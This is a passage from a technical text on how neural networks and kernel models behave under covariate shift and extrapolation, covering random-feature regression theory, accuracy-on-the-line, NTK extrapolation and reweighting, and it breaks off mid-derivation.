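The kernel formula gives the error for one shift at a time and needs the whole overlap matrix, so it offers no quick way to tell a harmful shift from a harmless one. Width does not appear in the formula because the kernel is fixed. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, derived rules for which shifts are harmful and how width affects the error by assuming much more about the data.

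The inputs are Gaussian vectors with $d$ coordinates and mean zero, and a shift changes only their covariance matrix. The target is a linear function with random, independent coefficients of equal typical size, and the labels carry noise of variance $\varepsilon^2$. The learner is a random-feature model with $m$ hidden units, fitted by ridge regression. Random matrix theory gives the limit of the error as the number of examples $n$, the dimension $d$ and the width $m$ grow together in fixed proportions. Simulations with $d=512$ agree well with this limit.

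Assuming a linear target is less restrictive than it looks, because when $n$ grows only in proportion to $d$, a random-feature model can learn only the linear part of a target, and the rest acts like extra label noise. This also limits the theory, because if inputs have the same average variance in training and testing, an infinitely wide model has exactly the same error as linear ridge regression with a larger ridge penalty.

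### Linear regression

Ordinary least squares with more examples than coefficients already shows the main effect. Let $s_i$ be the training variance along the $i$-th eigenvector of the training covariance matrix, and $r_i$ the test variance along the same direction. For $n > d+1$, the shifted error is

$$E_q = \varepsilon^2\,\frac{d}{n-d-1}\cdot\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{r_i}{s_i}.$$

When training inputs barely vary along a direction, they provide little information about its coefficient, so the fitted coefficient has a variance proportional to $1/s_i$. The test error weights this variance by $r_i$, which makes the error along that direction proportional to $r_i/s_i$. Without a shift every ratio is 1, so the average ratio is the factor by which the shift multiplies the error. The ratio is also the diagonal overlap from the worked example with 100 coordinates. The fit is unbiased, so without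 label noise no shift would increase the error.

Suppose the training variance $s_i$ is 2 in a third of the directions and ½ in the rest, and let the test variances be proportional to $s_i^\theta$, with both sets of variances averaging 1. Then $\theta=1$ means no shift, and smaller values move test variance from the directions with training variance 2 to those with training variance ½.

| $\theta$ | Test variance, strong directions | Test variance, weak directions | Shifted error ÷ matched error |
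|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.67 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| −1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.83 |

The factor stays between 0.5 and 2 for any $\theta$. It is 0.5 when all the test variance lies in the strong directions and 2 when all of it lies in the weak ones.

### Easier and harder shifts

Tripuraneni and colleagues turned this pattern into a definition. One shift is easier than another if the ratio of its test variance to the other's, taken direction by direction, never falls as training variance rises, and if its total test variance is no larger. A shift is "hard" if it is harder than no shift, which requires that $r_i/s_i$ never rise with $s_i$. In the table, each lower value of $\theta$ gives a harder shift.

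For linear regression the proof takes one line. If $r_i$ belongs to the easier shift and $r_i'$ to the harder one,

$$\sum_i\frac{r_i}{s_i} = \sum_i r_i'\cdot\frac{r_i}{r_i'}\cdot\frac1{s_i} \;\le\; \frac{\sum_i r_i}{\sum_i r_i'}\,\sum_i\frac{r_i'}{s_i} \;\le\; \sum_i\frac{r_i'}{s_i}.$$

The first inequality holds because $r_i/r_i'$ rises with $s_i$ while $1/s_i$ falls, so the average of their product is at most the product of their averages.

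In a random-feature model the weight on each $r_i$ is no longer $1/s_i$. The bias, for instance, is

$$\frac1d\sum_i r_i\left(\frac{c}{s_i+c}\right)^2,$$

where $c$ is an effective ridge in units of input variance and $c/(s_i+c)$ is the share of direction $i$ that the average fit leaves unlearned. This weight also falls as $s_i$ rises, so a harder shift always has at least as much bias, provided the average input variance stays the same.

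The total error needs one more condition, because part of the variance weights $r_i$ by $s_i/(s_i+c)^2$, which rises until $s_i=c$ and then falls. The condition is $\varepsilon^2\le\omega$, where $\omega$ measures how nonlinear the hidden units are. It is the variance left over after the best linear fit to a unit's output, divided by the squared slope of that fit. It is zero for linear units and about 0.36 for ReLU units when the average input variance is 1. When the noise variance $\varepsilon^2$ exceeds $\omega$, the order can reverse. In a test with four input dimensions per example and a noise variance of 4, the error rose as the shifts became easier, because the fit absorbed a lot of noise along the strong directions.

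Equal average variance is a real restriction, although standardizing the inputs roughly enforces it. If the typical size of the inputs changes, a nonlinear unit's average slope may also change, and the model then over- or underestimates every coefficient by the same factor. ReLU units avoid this problem because their average slope does not depend on the size of the inputs.

Many pairs of shifts have no order at all. Tripuraneni and colleagues give an example with four training variances, two of whose shifts are these:

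| Training variance | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test variance, shift C | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Test variance, shift D | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| C ÷ D | 1/6 | 3 | 5 | 2/5 |

The first three ratios rise as the training variance falls, which would make C the harder shift, but the last one breaks this pattern. Under the bias formula, the harder shift depends on how much the model has learned. A model that has learned little ($c=1$) leaves 79% of the target's variance unlearned under C and 77% under D, while one that has learned more ($c=0.1$) leaves 26% under C and 34% under D. In Tripuraneni and colleagues' calculations of the total error, the two curves cross as the width changes, and also as the shape of the activation function changes at fixed width.

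One direction out of four was enough to make the order fail, and a real shift in images or text changes thousands. Shift D is not comparable with the unshifted case. For shifts that can't be ordered, Tripuraneni and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on the error, but these are tight only if $r_i/s_i$ is close to 1 for every $i$. The order is therefore more useful for explaining why a shift hurt than for classifying an arbitrary shift.

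### What more width does

With zero ridge, a random-feature model can fit its training labels exactly once its width reaches the number of examples. This point, $m=n$, is the interpolation threshold. Near it, small changes in the data or in the random hidden weights produce large changes in the fit, and the error rises to a peak.

Beyond the threshold, the effective ridge $c$ stops depending on the width. If one collects the terms in Tripuraneni and colleagues' formula that still do, the shifted error becomes

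$$E_q(m) = E_q(\infty) + \frac{n}{m-n}\,T\,G_q, \qquad G_q = \omega+\frac1d\sum_i r_i\,\frac{c}{s_i+c}.$$

The factor $T$ depends on the training distribution, the noise and the ratio of examples to dimensions, but not on the width or the test distribution. The matched error has the same form, with $s_i$ in place of $r_i$ in $G$. The whole width-dependent term comes from the randomness of the hidden weights.

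We can read two predictions off this expression. A hard shift has $G_q \ge G_p$, because it moves test variance to directions where the unlearned share is larger. The gap between shifted and matched error therefore never grows with width beyond the threshold. And since only $n/(m-n)$ changes with width, eliminating it gives a straight line,

$$E_q(m) = E_q(\infty) + \frac{G_q}{G_p}\,\big(E_p(m)-E_p(\infty)\big),$$

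with a slope of at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones.

For the two-level example with ReLU units, twice as many examples as dimensions and $\varepsilon^2=0.1$, the slopes at $\theta=2$, $0$ and $-1$ are 0.91, 1.14 and 1.23. They are closer to 1 than the factors for linear regression because $\omega$ contributes equally to both errors. At $\theta=-1$ the errors are as follows:

| Width ÷ examples | Matched error | Shifted error | Gap | Shifted ÷ matched |
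|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.412 | 0.572 | 0.160 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 0.185 | 0.292 | 0.107 | 1.58 |
| Infinite | 0.109 | 0.198 | 0.089 | 1.82 |

Whether width protects against the shift depends on the measure. At infinite width, the gap between the two errors falls by almost half, but their ratio rises. This is because width removes a component of the error that affected both distributions, and the remaining error is more sensitive to the shift. The wider model is still better for a practitioner who cares about absolute error on shifted inputs, but the theory doesn't support the stronger idea that enough width makes a model unaffected by the shift.

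Both predictions hold only when the width exceeds the number of examples. Below that threshold, $c$ also changes with width, and the relation between the two errors curves strongly. Very narrow models predict little better than a constant, so their errors on the two distributions are similar. The exact line also requires a zero ridge, though a small ridge bends it only slightly. With equal average variances, bias never rises with width on either side of the threshold.

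### The best ridge under a shift

At infinite width, again with equal average variances, the best ridge is proportional to $\varepsilon^2-\omega$ for every shift. The nonlinearity of the units already acts like a ridge of size $\omega$, so the explicit ridge only has to make up the difference between $\omega$ and $\varepsilon^2$, and it should be negative when $\varepsilon^2<\omega$. Under the noise condition above, $\varepsilon^2\le\omega$, an infinitely wide model with zero ridge is therefore already regularized at least as strongly as it should be. With the best ridge, harder shifts have higher error at any noise level.

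At finite width, the best ridge depends on the test distribution, even for a target with random, equally spread coefficients. Tripuraneni and colleagues calculated it for variance levels of 4 and ¼, with $n=2d$ and $\varepsilon^2=1$. Below the interpolation threshold, the best ridge was much larger for a hard shift than for the training distribution. When they tuned the ridge on the training distribution, the error under hard shifts still rose over some range of widths before falling again. Tuning it on the test distribution removed this hump. Patil and colleagues later proved that, for ridge regression with general features, tuning the ridge to the test distribution makes the error change monotonically with the ratio of features to examples, even under a shift.

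### Straight lines in trained networks

The linear relation attracted attention because researchers had already seen a similar one in image classifiers. In the shorter conference paper *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, the same three researchers replotted many networks' published accuracies on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, against their accuracies on two altered test sets. The fitted slope was 1.37 for greyscale images, their hard case, and 0.95 for images that human annotators had agreed about, their easy case.

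Both slopes fall on the predicted side of 1, but this is a weak test. The labels "hard" and "easy" come from how the test sets were made, not from comparing variances in each direction, and images with clearer labels could raise the accuracy of almost any classifier. The theorem also concerns squared error in models that differ only in width, while the plotted networks differ in architecture and in many other ways.

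Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested the pattern on a far larger scale, with more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted shifted accuracy against matched accuracy after applying the inverse of the normal distribution function to both, which makes the trends straighter. Among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a straight line explained 99.7% of the variance in accuracy on a newly collected version of the test set. For satellite images from later years, with accuracy measured on the worst-performing world region, a straight line explained 98.4% of the variance.

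On CIFAR-10, changing the model size, regularization, optimizer, length of training or amount of training data (from 1% to 80% of the dataset) moved a model along the line but not off it. Kernel machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same line as deep networks.

The random-feature theorem explains only part of this regularity. In the theorem, changing the number of examples changes $c$, which changes both the slope and the intercept, so models trained on 1% and 80% of the data should generally lie on different lines. The shared line is also weak evidence about whether networks behave like kernels, because models with fixed features and models that learn features both follow it.

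Miller and colleagues offered a different explanation, which makes no reference to how the classifier was trained. Suppose the inputs of two classes are Gaussian with means $\pm\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The accuracy of a linear classifier with weight vector $v$ is then $\Phi(v\cdot\mu/\sigma\|v\|)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Let the shift multiply $\mu$ by $a$, multiply $\sigma$ by $g$, and add a fixed-length vector in a random direction to the mean. In high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any $v$ chosen without knowledge of it, so

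$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) \approx \frac{a}{g}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{matched accuracy}),$$

with a deviation of order $1/\sqrt d$. The classifier's history drops out, which fits the data better. But a shift of this kind generally changes the labelling rule as well as the inputs, so it is not pure covariate shift.

### Where the line weakens or turns

The two explanations differ in which changes in covariance they allow. Tripuraneni and colleagues' line holds for any pair of training and test covariance matrices, as long as only the width varies. Miller and colleagues' line requires the test covariance within each class to be a multiple of the training covariance. Otherwise, the effect of the shift depends on how a classifier weights strong and weak directions, and a ridge penalty can improve robustness.

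Adding Gaussian noise of variance $\tau$ to images raises each direction's variance from $s_i$ to $s_i+\tau$. The ratio $1+\tau/s_i$ is largest in the weak directions, so this is a hard shift by Tripuraneni and colleagues' definition. On CIFAR-10 images with such noise, the line explained only 44% of the variance across Miller and colleagues' models. When they gave the noise the same covariance as the images, the line explained 93%. These results don't refute the random-feature theorem, since the models varied in more than width, but they do show that a hard shift is not enough reason to expect a line across a mixed collection of models.

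Other failures are more serious. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting tumours, the test images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. Both networks and random-feature models showed this spread, and it persisted after Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs per model. Strong data augmentation reduced the spread but did not remove it. Among models trained from scratch on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, the line explained only 54% of the variance in performance at new camera sites.

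The trend can also reverse. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases in several datasets where models that did better on matched data did worse on shifted data. They argue that earlier studies could have missed such cases because of the models they selected, and show that the reversal can occur even in a minimal linear setting. Beyond its threshold, the random-feature theorem never gives a negative slope, because $G_q$ and $G_p$ are both positive. A reversal can therefore occur only if the models differ in something other than width, such as how much they rely on features that predict the label only in the training data.

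A strong overall correlation can also hide the differences that matter when choosing a model. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), a study of language models, therefore first removes the part of each shifted score that matched performance predicts. It then tests whether a good result on one shifted test set goes with a good result on another.

### Disagreement between models

If the line were known, one could estimate shifted error without labels from the new distribution. Christina Baek and colleagues proposed a way to find it in 2022. They trained pairs of networks that differed only in their randomness and measured how often the two agreed on matched and on shifted inputs. When accuracy followed a line, agreement followed a line with nearly the same slope and intercept.

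Lee, Moniri and colleagues examined this claim for random-feature models in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023), measuring disagreement as the mean squared difference between two models' outputs. If the models share their training data but have different hidden weights, shifted disagreement is exactly proportional to matched disagreement beyond the threshold with zero ridge, and the slope is $G_q/G_p$, the same as for error. If the training data also differ, the relationship is still linear with this slope. If the models share their hidden weights and differ only in their training data, the relationship is not exactly linear.

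The intercepts, however, need not match. Disagreement between two models trained on the same data is twice the width-dependent term in the error, so it vanishes at infinite width and its line passes through the origin. The error line does not, because $E_q(\infty)$ and $E_p(\infty)$ include mistakes that both models share. In the example above, the error line is $E_q = 1.23\,E_p + 0.064$. Using the disagreement line instead would predict a shifted error of 0.134 at infinite width, where the true value is 0.198.

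Lee, Moniri and colleagues also fitted random-feature models, with widths from 3,000 to 49,000, to 1,000 images at a time from CIFAR-10, a smaller version of ImageNet, and one hospital in Camelyon17. The shifted test images were corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images and, for Camelyon17, images from another hospital. Disagreement followed a line in all three, despite the non-Gaussian inputs. Error followed no clear line on ImageNet or Camelyon17, which they attribute to a change in the labelling rule. Disagreement does not depend on the test labels, so it can follow a line even when error does not. Because they trained only the output weights, these experiments don't explain why slopes and intercepts nearly coincided in Baek and colleagues' trained networks.

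### Input dimension, width and size

Linear models have no hidden units, so the only way to enlarge them is to add input dimensions. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, studied how adding dimensions affects a linear model under a shift, then compared the result with trained networks. Their model has more dimensions than examples, and its weight vector is the smallest-norm one that fits the noisy labels exactly.

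Suppose the data have $k$ strong directions and $R$ weak ones of equal variance, with $k$ much smaller than $n$ and $R$ large relative to $n$. A shift multiplies the test variance by $\alpha_s$ in the strong directions and by $\alpha_w$ in the weak ones. Up to constant factors, the variance of the fit per unit of label noise is

$$\alpha_s\,\frac kn + \alpha_w\,\frac nR .$$

The first term is the usual error from estimating $k$ coefficients from $n$ examples. The second is the error from fitting label noise with the weak directions, and it shrinks as their number grows. Extra dimensions therefore protect against shifts in the weak directions but not in the strong ones. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for bias, where a shift among the strong directions can raise the number of examples required from order $k$ to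 order $k^3$.

Adding dimensions can turn a helpful shift into a harmful one. In a simulation with $n=60$ and $k=10$, Mallinar and colleagues doubled the variance of the strong directions and cut that of the weak ones to a tenth. Ignoring constants, the formula predicts that this shift becomes harmful above about 334 input dimensions. Below that number, error falls more in the weak directions than it rises in the strong ones, and above it, the rise is larger. The simulation showed such a crossover. The partial order cannot rank this shift, which favours the strong directions but also raises the total variance.

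They then trained three-layer ReLU networks to fit noisy labels almost perfectly, using Gaussian inputs and a linear target. When the inputs had more dimensions than there were examples, error fell under the shifts that the linear theory predicts should help and rose under those it predicts should hurt. When there were more examples than dimensions, both kinds of shift raised the error above its value without a shift, though the supposedly helpful ones raised it less. The hidden width made no difference in either case.

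Deep image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 followed the second pattern. Blurring, which removes variance from the images, made linear interpolators more accurate but deep classifiers less accurate, though it hurt them less than adding noise did. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so there are fewer input dimensions than examples even when the network has many more weights than examples. The agreement in the first pattern is also partly expected, since a network that learns a linear target from few Gaussian examples is likely to stay close to a linear fit.

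These results conflict with the random-feature prediction only if hidden width means the same thing in both models. In a random-feature model, more width only improves the average over random hidden weights. Averaging the outputs of many narrower models, fitted to the same data with different hidden weights, would remove the same error, provided each model is past the threshold. More width brings the model closer to a fixed limiting kernel but cannot improve that kernel.

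In a network that trains all its layers, the hidden weights adapt to the data. A one-hidden-layer network then has about $md$ trained weights instead of $m$, so it can often fit $n$ labels at a width far below $n$, and $m=n$ no longer marks the threshold. Added width may also change how far the features move, and this effect depends on how the network is scaled. Tripuraneni and colleagues list the NTK and feature learning as directions for further work, so their theorem on the gap applies to neither.

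In practice, the effect of model size is even harder to isolate, since larger models often also have different architectures, more data or longer training. Miller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments separate some of these factors. In them, larger models did better on shifted images to the extent that they did better on matched ones. Among models with equal accuracy on matched images, the larger ones had no visible advantage on shifted images.

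## Inputs beyond the range of the training data

The shifts discussed so far mostly send test inputs to regions where training inputs are rare but present. A harder case is a test input in a region where the training density is zero, such as a patient older than anyone in a hospital's records. The density ratio is undefined there, and reweighting cannot help because there is no training example to weight. (Ratios that are finite but very large cause a different problem, which concerns estimation.) The training labels put no constraint on the target in that region either. A kernel method still makes a prediction,

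$$\hat f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n c_i\,K(x,x_i),$$

with coefficients $c_i$ that depend only on the training data. As $x$ moves away from the data, the prediction changes only through the kernel.

### Straight lines from the origin

Consider a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, which are the trainable constants that most networks add to each unit's input. If all weights start as independent Gaussians with variance 1, the two averages in its NTK add up to

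$$\Theta(x,x') = \|x\|\,\|x'\|\;\frac{\sin\varphi + 2(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi}{2\pi},$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two inputs. Multiplying $x$ by a positive number $t$ leaves the angle unchanged, so $\Theta(tx,x') = t\,\Theta(x,x')$ and therefore

$$\hat f(tx) = t\,\hat f(x).$$

The prediction is exactly linear along any ray from the origin, whatever the labels were.

This scaling is no longer exact when the network has biases. Adding them is equivalent to appending a 1 to every input, so the point at distance $t$ in direction $v$ becomes $(tv, 1)$. The angle between this point and $(v,0)$ is about $1/t$, which approaches zero far from the origin. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, used this to prove a theorem for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss in the kernel regime. Along any direction $v$, the slope of the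 prediction between $tv$ and $(t+h)v$ approaches a constant $\beta_v$, which depends on the direction and the training data, with an error of at most order $1/t$. Far from the data, such a network can therefore match only targets that are nearly linear along each ray.

A linear target meets this requirement, but the network must also find the right slope in every direction. The formula for $\Theta$ shows when it does, because

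$$\Theta(x,x') - \Theta(x,-x') = x\cdot x'.$$

If the target is linear and the training set contains the negative of each of its inputs, the two coefficients in each pair are equal and opposite, so the prediction is a sum of terms $c_i\,x\cdot x_i$, which is linear in $x$. A linear function that agrees with the target at $d$ linearly independent inputs agrees with it everywhere, so an orthogonal basis and its negatives ($2d$ examples) are enough for exact extrapolation. For random training inputs, Xu and colleagues proved that the fit converges to the linear target as the number of examples grows, provided the support of the training distribution contains a connected set that meets every ray from the origin. A cube centred on the origin satisfies this condition, but a cube in which one coordinate is always positive does not.

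Both proofs leave out biases, and including them changes the prediction outside the training range. Suppose the hidden units have trainable biases that start with the same variance as the weights, and the NTK fits $y=x$ without noise at every point of $[-1,1]$. At $x=3$ the fit gives about 2.3 instead of 3. A function that falls below the line outside the interval has a smaller kernel norm than the line, so kernel regression produces such a function instead. More data inside the interval would not change this.

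### Fitting a parabola

For example, linear extrapolation from $[-1,1]$ must fail for the target $x^2$. The tangent at $x=1$ has slope 2, so it reaches $1+2\times2 = 5$ at $x=3$, where the target is 9. At $x=10$ it gives 19 instead of 100.

When the NTK with biases fits $x^2$ throughout the training interval, its slope drops from 2 just inside the edge to about 0.9 outside, so it doesn't follow the tangent and predicts about 2.8 at $x=3$. The slope can jump at the last training point because training the hidden weights adds the step function $\sigma'$ to the kernel's features.

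A random-feature model lacks this step function and behaves differently. In *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019) showed that, with one-dimensional inputs, such a model minimizes a weighted average of its squared second derivative. For a suitable initialization the result is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. They also found that when the hidden units adapt during training, the bends that ReLU units put in the network's output gather at training points, so the fit approaches a linear spline, which joins neighbouring points with straight segments. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020) describes the same contrast.

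These fits extrapolate differently from the same five training points at $-1$, $-0.5$, $0$, $0.5$ and $1$:

| Fit to $x^2$ | Slope beyond $x=1$ | Prediction at $x=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| NTK with biases, both layers trained | about 0.86 | 2.7 |
| Natural cubic spline | 1.71 | 4.4 |
| Linear spline, continuing its last segment | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Truth | rising from 2 to 6 | 9 |

With more training points, both splines approach the tangent's prediction of 5, while the NTK prediction stays near 2.8. All three fits are straight or almost straight outside the data, but their slopes differ. Correctly predicting that a network will extrapolate linearly therefore gives little information about its error.

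### Experiments on linear extrapolation

Xu and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two or four layers and widths of 64 to 512 on simple functions of one, two or eight variables. To test for linearity, they chose 5,000 random directions for each trained network and fitted a straight line to 100 predictions along each direction, starting at the edge of the training region. Across more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings, the line explained over 99% of the variance in more than 96% of cases. Any finite ReLU network must eventually become linear along each direction, but the experiments show that this usually happens almost as soon as the inputs leave the training region.

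The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. With suitable training settings, they did extrapolate the sum of absolute values, which is linear along every ray from the origin but isn't a linear function. They also extrapolated linear targets well when the training inputs covered all directions, but the error was much larger when one coordinate was fixed at 0.1 in training, or when some coordinates were always positive or always negative. Xu and colleagues also tested the bias-free NTK itself on 100 training sets, each made by randomly rotating a basis and its negatives. Its error on a linear target was zero up to machine precision.

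Building the nonlinear part of a task into the network can get around this limitation, but the designer has to know which operation the task needs. For example, an algorithm can find shortest paths in a graph by repeatedly adding edge lengths to known distances and taking the minimum. Xu and colleagues used graph neural networks, which update each node from its neighbours, for this task. If the architecture takes the minimum, the trained part has to learn only the addition, which is linear. Such networks extrapolated well to unseen graphs and edge lengths, whereas networks that summed over neighbours did not.

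### Quadratic extrapolation near the origin

Adding the same vector to every input changes the NTK, so predicting far from the origin with training data near it is a different problem from predicting near the origin with training data far away. In *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Kim (2025) analysed the second problem for an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network with biases. Kim proved that the prediction near the origin becomes quadratic as all the training inputs move infinitely far away in one common direction.

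A one-dimensional example shows where the curvature comes from. With a single training example at $-T$, where $T$ is large, and label $y$, the kernel prediction near the origin is

$$\hat f(x) \approx \frac{y}{2\pi T}\,\big(1 - \pi x + 2x\arctan x\big).$$

For small $x$ the last term is close to $2x^2$, and the next term in its expansion is of order $x^4$. The curve in this example is therefore quadratic only near the origin, and it is almost straight again a few units away on either side. Kim, by contrast, concludes that all derivatives beyond the second vanish.

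This result doesn't contradict the linear theorem, and it wouldn't help a network extrapolate the parabola above. The curvature comes from the kernel and would be there for any target. If the labels stay bounded as $T$ grows, the whole prediction also shrinks towards zero.

### What feature learning changes

A finite ReLU network is piecewise linear with finitely many pieces, so every ray eventually stays within one piece, and the output along the ray is linear from there on. This follows from the architecture alone, so it holds for any depth, with or without biases, and however far the features moved in training. Feature learning can change both the slope on the last piece and the distance at which that piece begins, because both depend on the final weights. A kernel calculation of $\beta_v$ therefore does not establish its value for a network outside the kernel regime.

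A common architectural component removes the linear growth. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a layer's units and divides by their standard deviation. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied its effect on the NTK. For any kernel, the ridgeless fit satisfies

$$|\hat f(x)| \le \sqrt{\Theta(x,x)}\;\sqrt{\mathbf y^\top\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\mathbf y}.$$

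The second factor depends only on the training set. In a two-layer ReLU network, $\Theta(x,x)$ grows like the square of the input's norm. Ziomek and colleagues proved that applying layer normalization at any one point in a fully connected network keeps $\Theta(x,x)$ below a constant, so the average prediction stays bounded however far away the input is. Without normalization, some training sets make the average prediction grow without limit.

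A network's output can also stay bounded when the network learns features. In a finite network without skip connections, the output of a normalization layer has the same length for every input, and the later layers map bounded values to bounded values, so the network's output is bounded. The size of the bound depends on the learned weights.

Ziomek and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on one-dimensional sine, linear and quadratic targets. Outside the training range, networks without normalization continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the predictions of those with it soon levelled off. They then trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested them on larger proteins. The networks explained 31% of the variance in this test without normalization and 50% with it, although both kinds did about equally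 well on proteins in the training range. Levelling off is not always better, because a bounded prediction must eventually be wrong for a target that rises without limit.

### Drift towards a constant

Deep networks with high-dimensional inputs often show a different pattern, in which predictions move towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found this in image and text models trained on eight datasets and tested on altered or unfamiliar inputs, such as blurred photographs, sketches and reviews by new users. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by how easily a simple classifier could tell it from the training data. The constant, which they call optimal, is the single output that minimizes the training loss if the model ignores its input. For squared loss this is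 the average label, and for cross-entropy it is the frequency of each class.

Shrinking outputs alone cannot explain the pattern. Some of the models predicted both a mean and a variance, and the variance rose on unfamiliar inputs, as expected if predictions move toward the optimal constant. The evidence from reviews is weaker because Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted reviews that the model misclassified.

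They traced the drift through the layers of trained networks. The weight matrices responded mainly to a small set of directions. These directions contained most of a training input's internal representation but less of an unfamiliar input's, so the signal from an unfamiliar input faded in the later layers and the output came mostly from the biases. With no input signal at all, the biases produced an output close to the optimal constant. The pattern was similar with layer normalization, with batch normalization (which rescales units using statistics over many examples) and with neither, so normalization does not explain the drift.

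A designer can use this by choosing a loss whose optimal constant prediction leads to a cautious action. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a model learned to predict the reward for each action, which was 1 for naming the correct class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The average reward for naming any class is −3.5, so a model whose predictions drift towards the averages will abstain. The model abstained more often as the images became noisier.

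### How both can hold

The two patterns concern different changes to the input. In a ReLU network without biases, $f(x) = \|x\|\,f(x/\|x\|)$, so changing the input's norm without changing its direction only rescales the output. Xu and colleagues studied how the prediction changes as the norm grows. Blurring a photograph or replacing it with a sketch mainly changes the direction, since pixel values stay within a fixed range. The supporting theory from Kang and colleagues likewise covers only inputs with norm at most one.

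The bias-free NTK can produce both patterns in a single example. Suppose there are $n$ training inputs of length 1, all perpendicular to one another, and a new input of length 1 perpendicular to all of them. Any two different inputs then have similarity $\rho = 1/2\pi \approx 0.16$, while each input has similarity 1 with itself. If $\bar y$ is the average training label, the ridgeless prediction is

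$$\hat f(x) = \frac{n\rho}{1-\rho+n\rho}\;\bar y .$$

With 100 examples, the prediction is 95% of the average label for every new input of this kind at the usual length, so it is close to the optimal constant. The prediction grows linearly as we scale up an input, so making the input ten times longer gives a prediction of 9.5 times the average label.

Real images are not all perpendicular, so the example is an idealization, but high-dimensional data can come closer to it than one-dimensional data. Ziomek and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the drift, which is that in high dimensions the NTK is nearly constant over inputs of moderate length. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) finds a related effect in deep ReLU kernels, which give a trivial prediction for test inputs uncorrelated with the training data. Drift towards a constant alone is therefore not evidence of feature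 learning, although the fading signal that Kang and colleagues measured does involve the trained weights.

The drift also has exceptions, because an input far from the training data can still strongly activate a learned feature. Adversarial images, which an attacker alters to cause errors, produced larger internal signals than ordinary ones and moved an MNIST classifier's outputs away from the constant. Random black and white specks had the same effect on a model that estimates age from faces. The model gave higher ages as the specks increased, and Kang and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

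The empirical NTK can describe such cases even when the features change, if it is tracked throughout training. If a test input has little similarity to the training inputs at every stage, the network's output for it stays roughly at its initial value. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) applies this view to a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on printed ones. Accuracy was relatively high for seven of the ten digits and poor for the other three. It was higher where the gradients for the printed digits were more similar to those for the training images.

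## Reweighting the training data

When the training data cover the test inputs, importance weighting makes the training loss of any fixed model an unbiased estimate of its test loss. The weights' effect on the trained model depends on whether it fits its training labels exactly. Gradient descent on squared loss with a fixed kernel, run to convergence, fits them exactly and reaches the same function whatever the positive weights. Weighted kernel regression that doesn't fit the labels exactly achieves nearly the best possible error rates under some shifts for which the standard proof for unweighted regression fails.

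### Why the weights drop out

Suppose training minimizes $\tfrac12\sum_i q_i\,(f(x_i)-y_i)^2$, with the positive weights $q_i$ on the diagonal of a matrix $Q$. With a fixed kernel and very small steps, the outputs at a new input $x$ and at the training inputs $X$ change by

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -k(x)^\top Q\,\big(f(X)-\mathbf y\big), \qquad \frac{df(X)}{dt} = -\mathbf K\,Q\,\big(f(X)-\mathbf y\big).$$

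If $\mathbf K$ has an inverse, the second equation gives $Q(f(X)-\mathbf y) = -\mathbf K^{-1}\,df(X)/dt$. Substituting this into the first removes $Q$, and for a model that starts at zero, integrating over time gives

$$f_t(x) = k(x)^\top \mathbf K^{-1} f_t(X).$$

Throughout training, the prediction at a new input $x$ is a fixed combination of the current predictions at the training inputs, so the weights can affect it only through those predictions. The training predictions converge to the labels because $\mathbf K Q$ has the same eigenvalues as $Q^{1/2}\mathbf K Q^{1/2}$, which are all positive. The prediction at $x$ therefore converges to $k(x)^\top\mathbf K^{-1}\mathbf y$ for any positive weights.

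The weights change how fast the model learns each example. If two training inputs have similarity 1 with themselves and 0 with each other, and their weights are 1 and 10, then at time 0.5 the model has learned 39% of the first label and 99% of the second. By time 5 it has learned over 99% of both, so the weights have almost no remaining effect.

A ridge changes this. Minimizing $\sum_i q_i(f(x_i)-y_i)^2+\lambda\|f\|_K^2$ gives

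$$\hat f(x) = k(x)^\top\big(\mathbf K+\lambda Q^{-1}\big)^{-1}\mathbf y,$$

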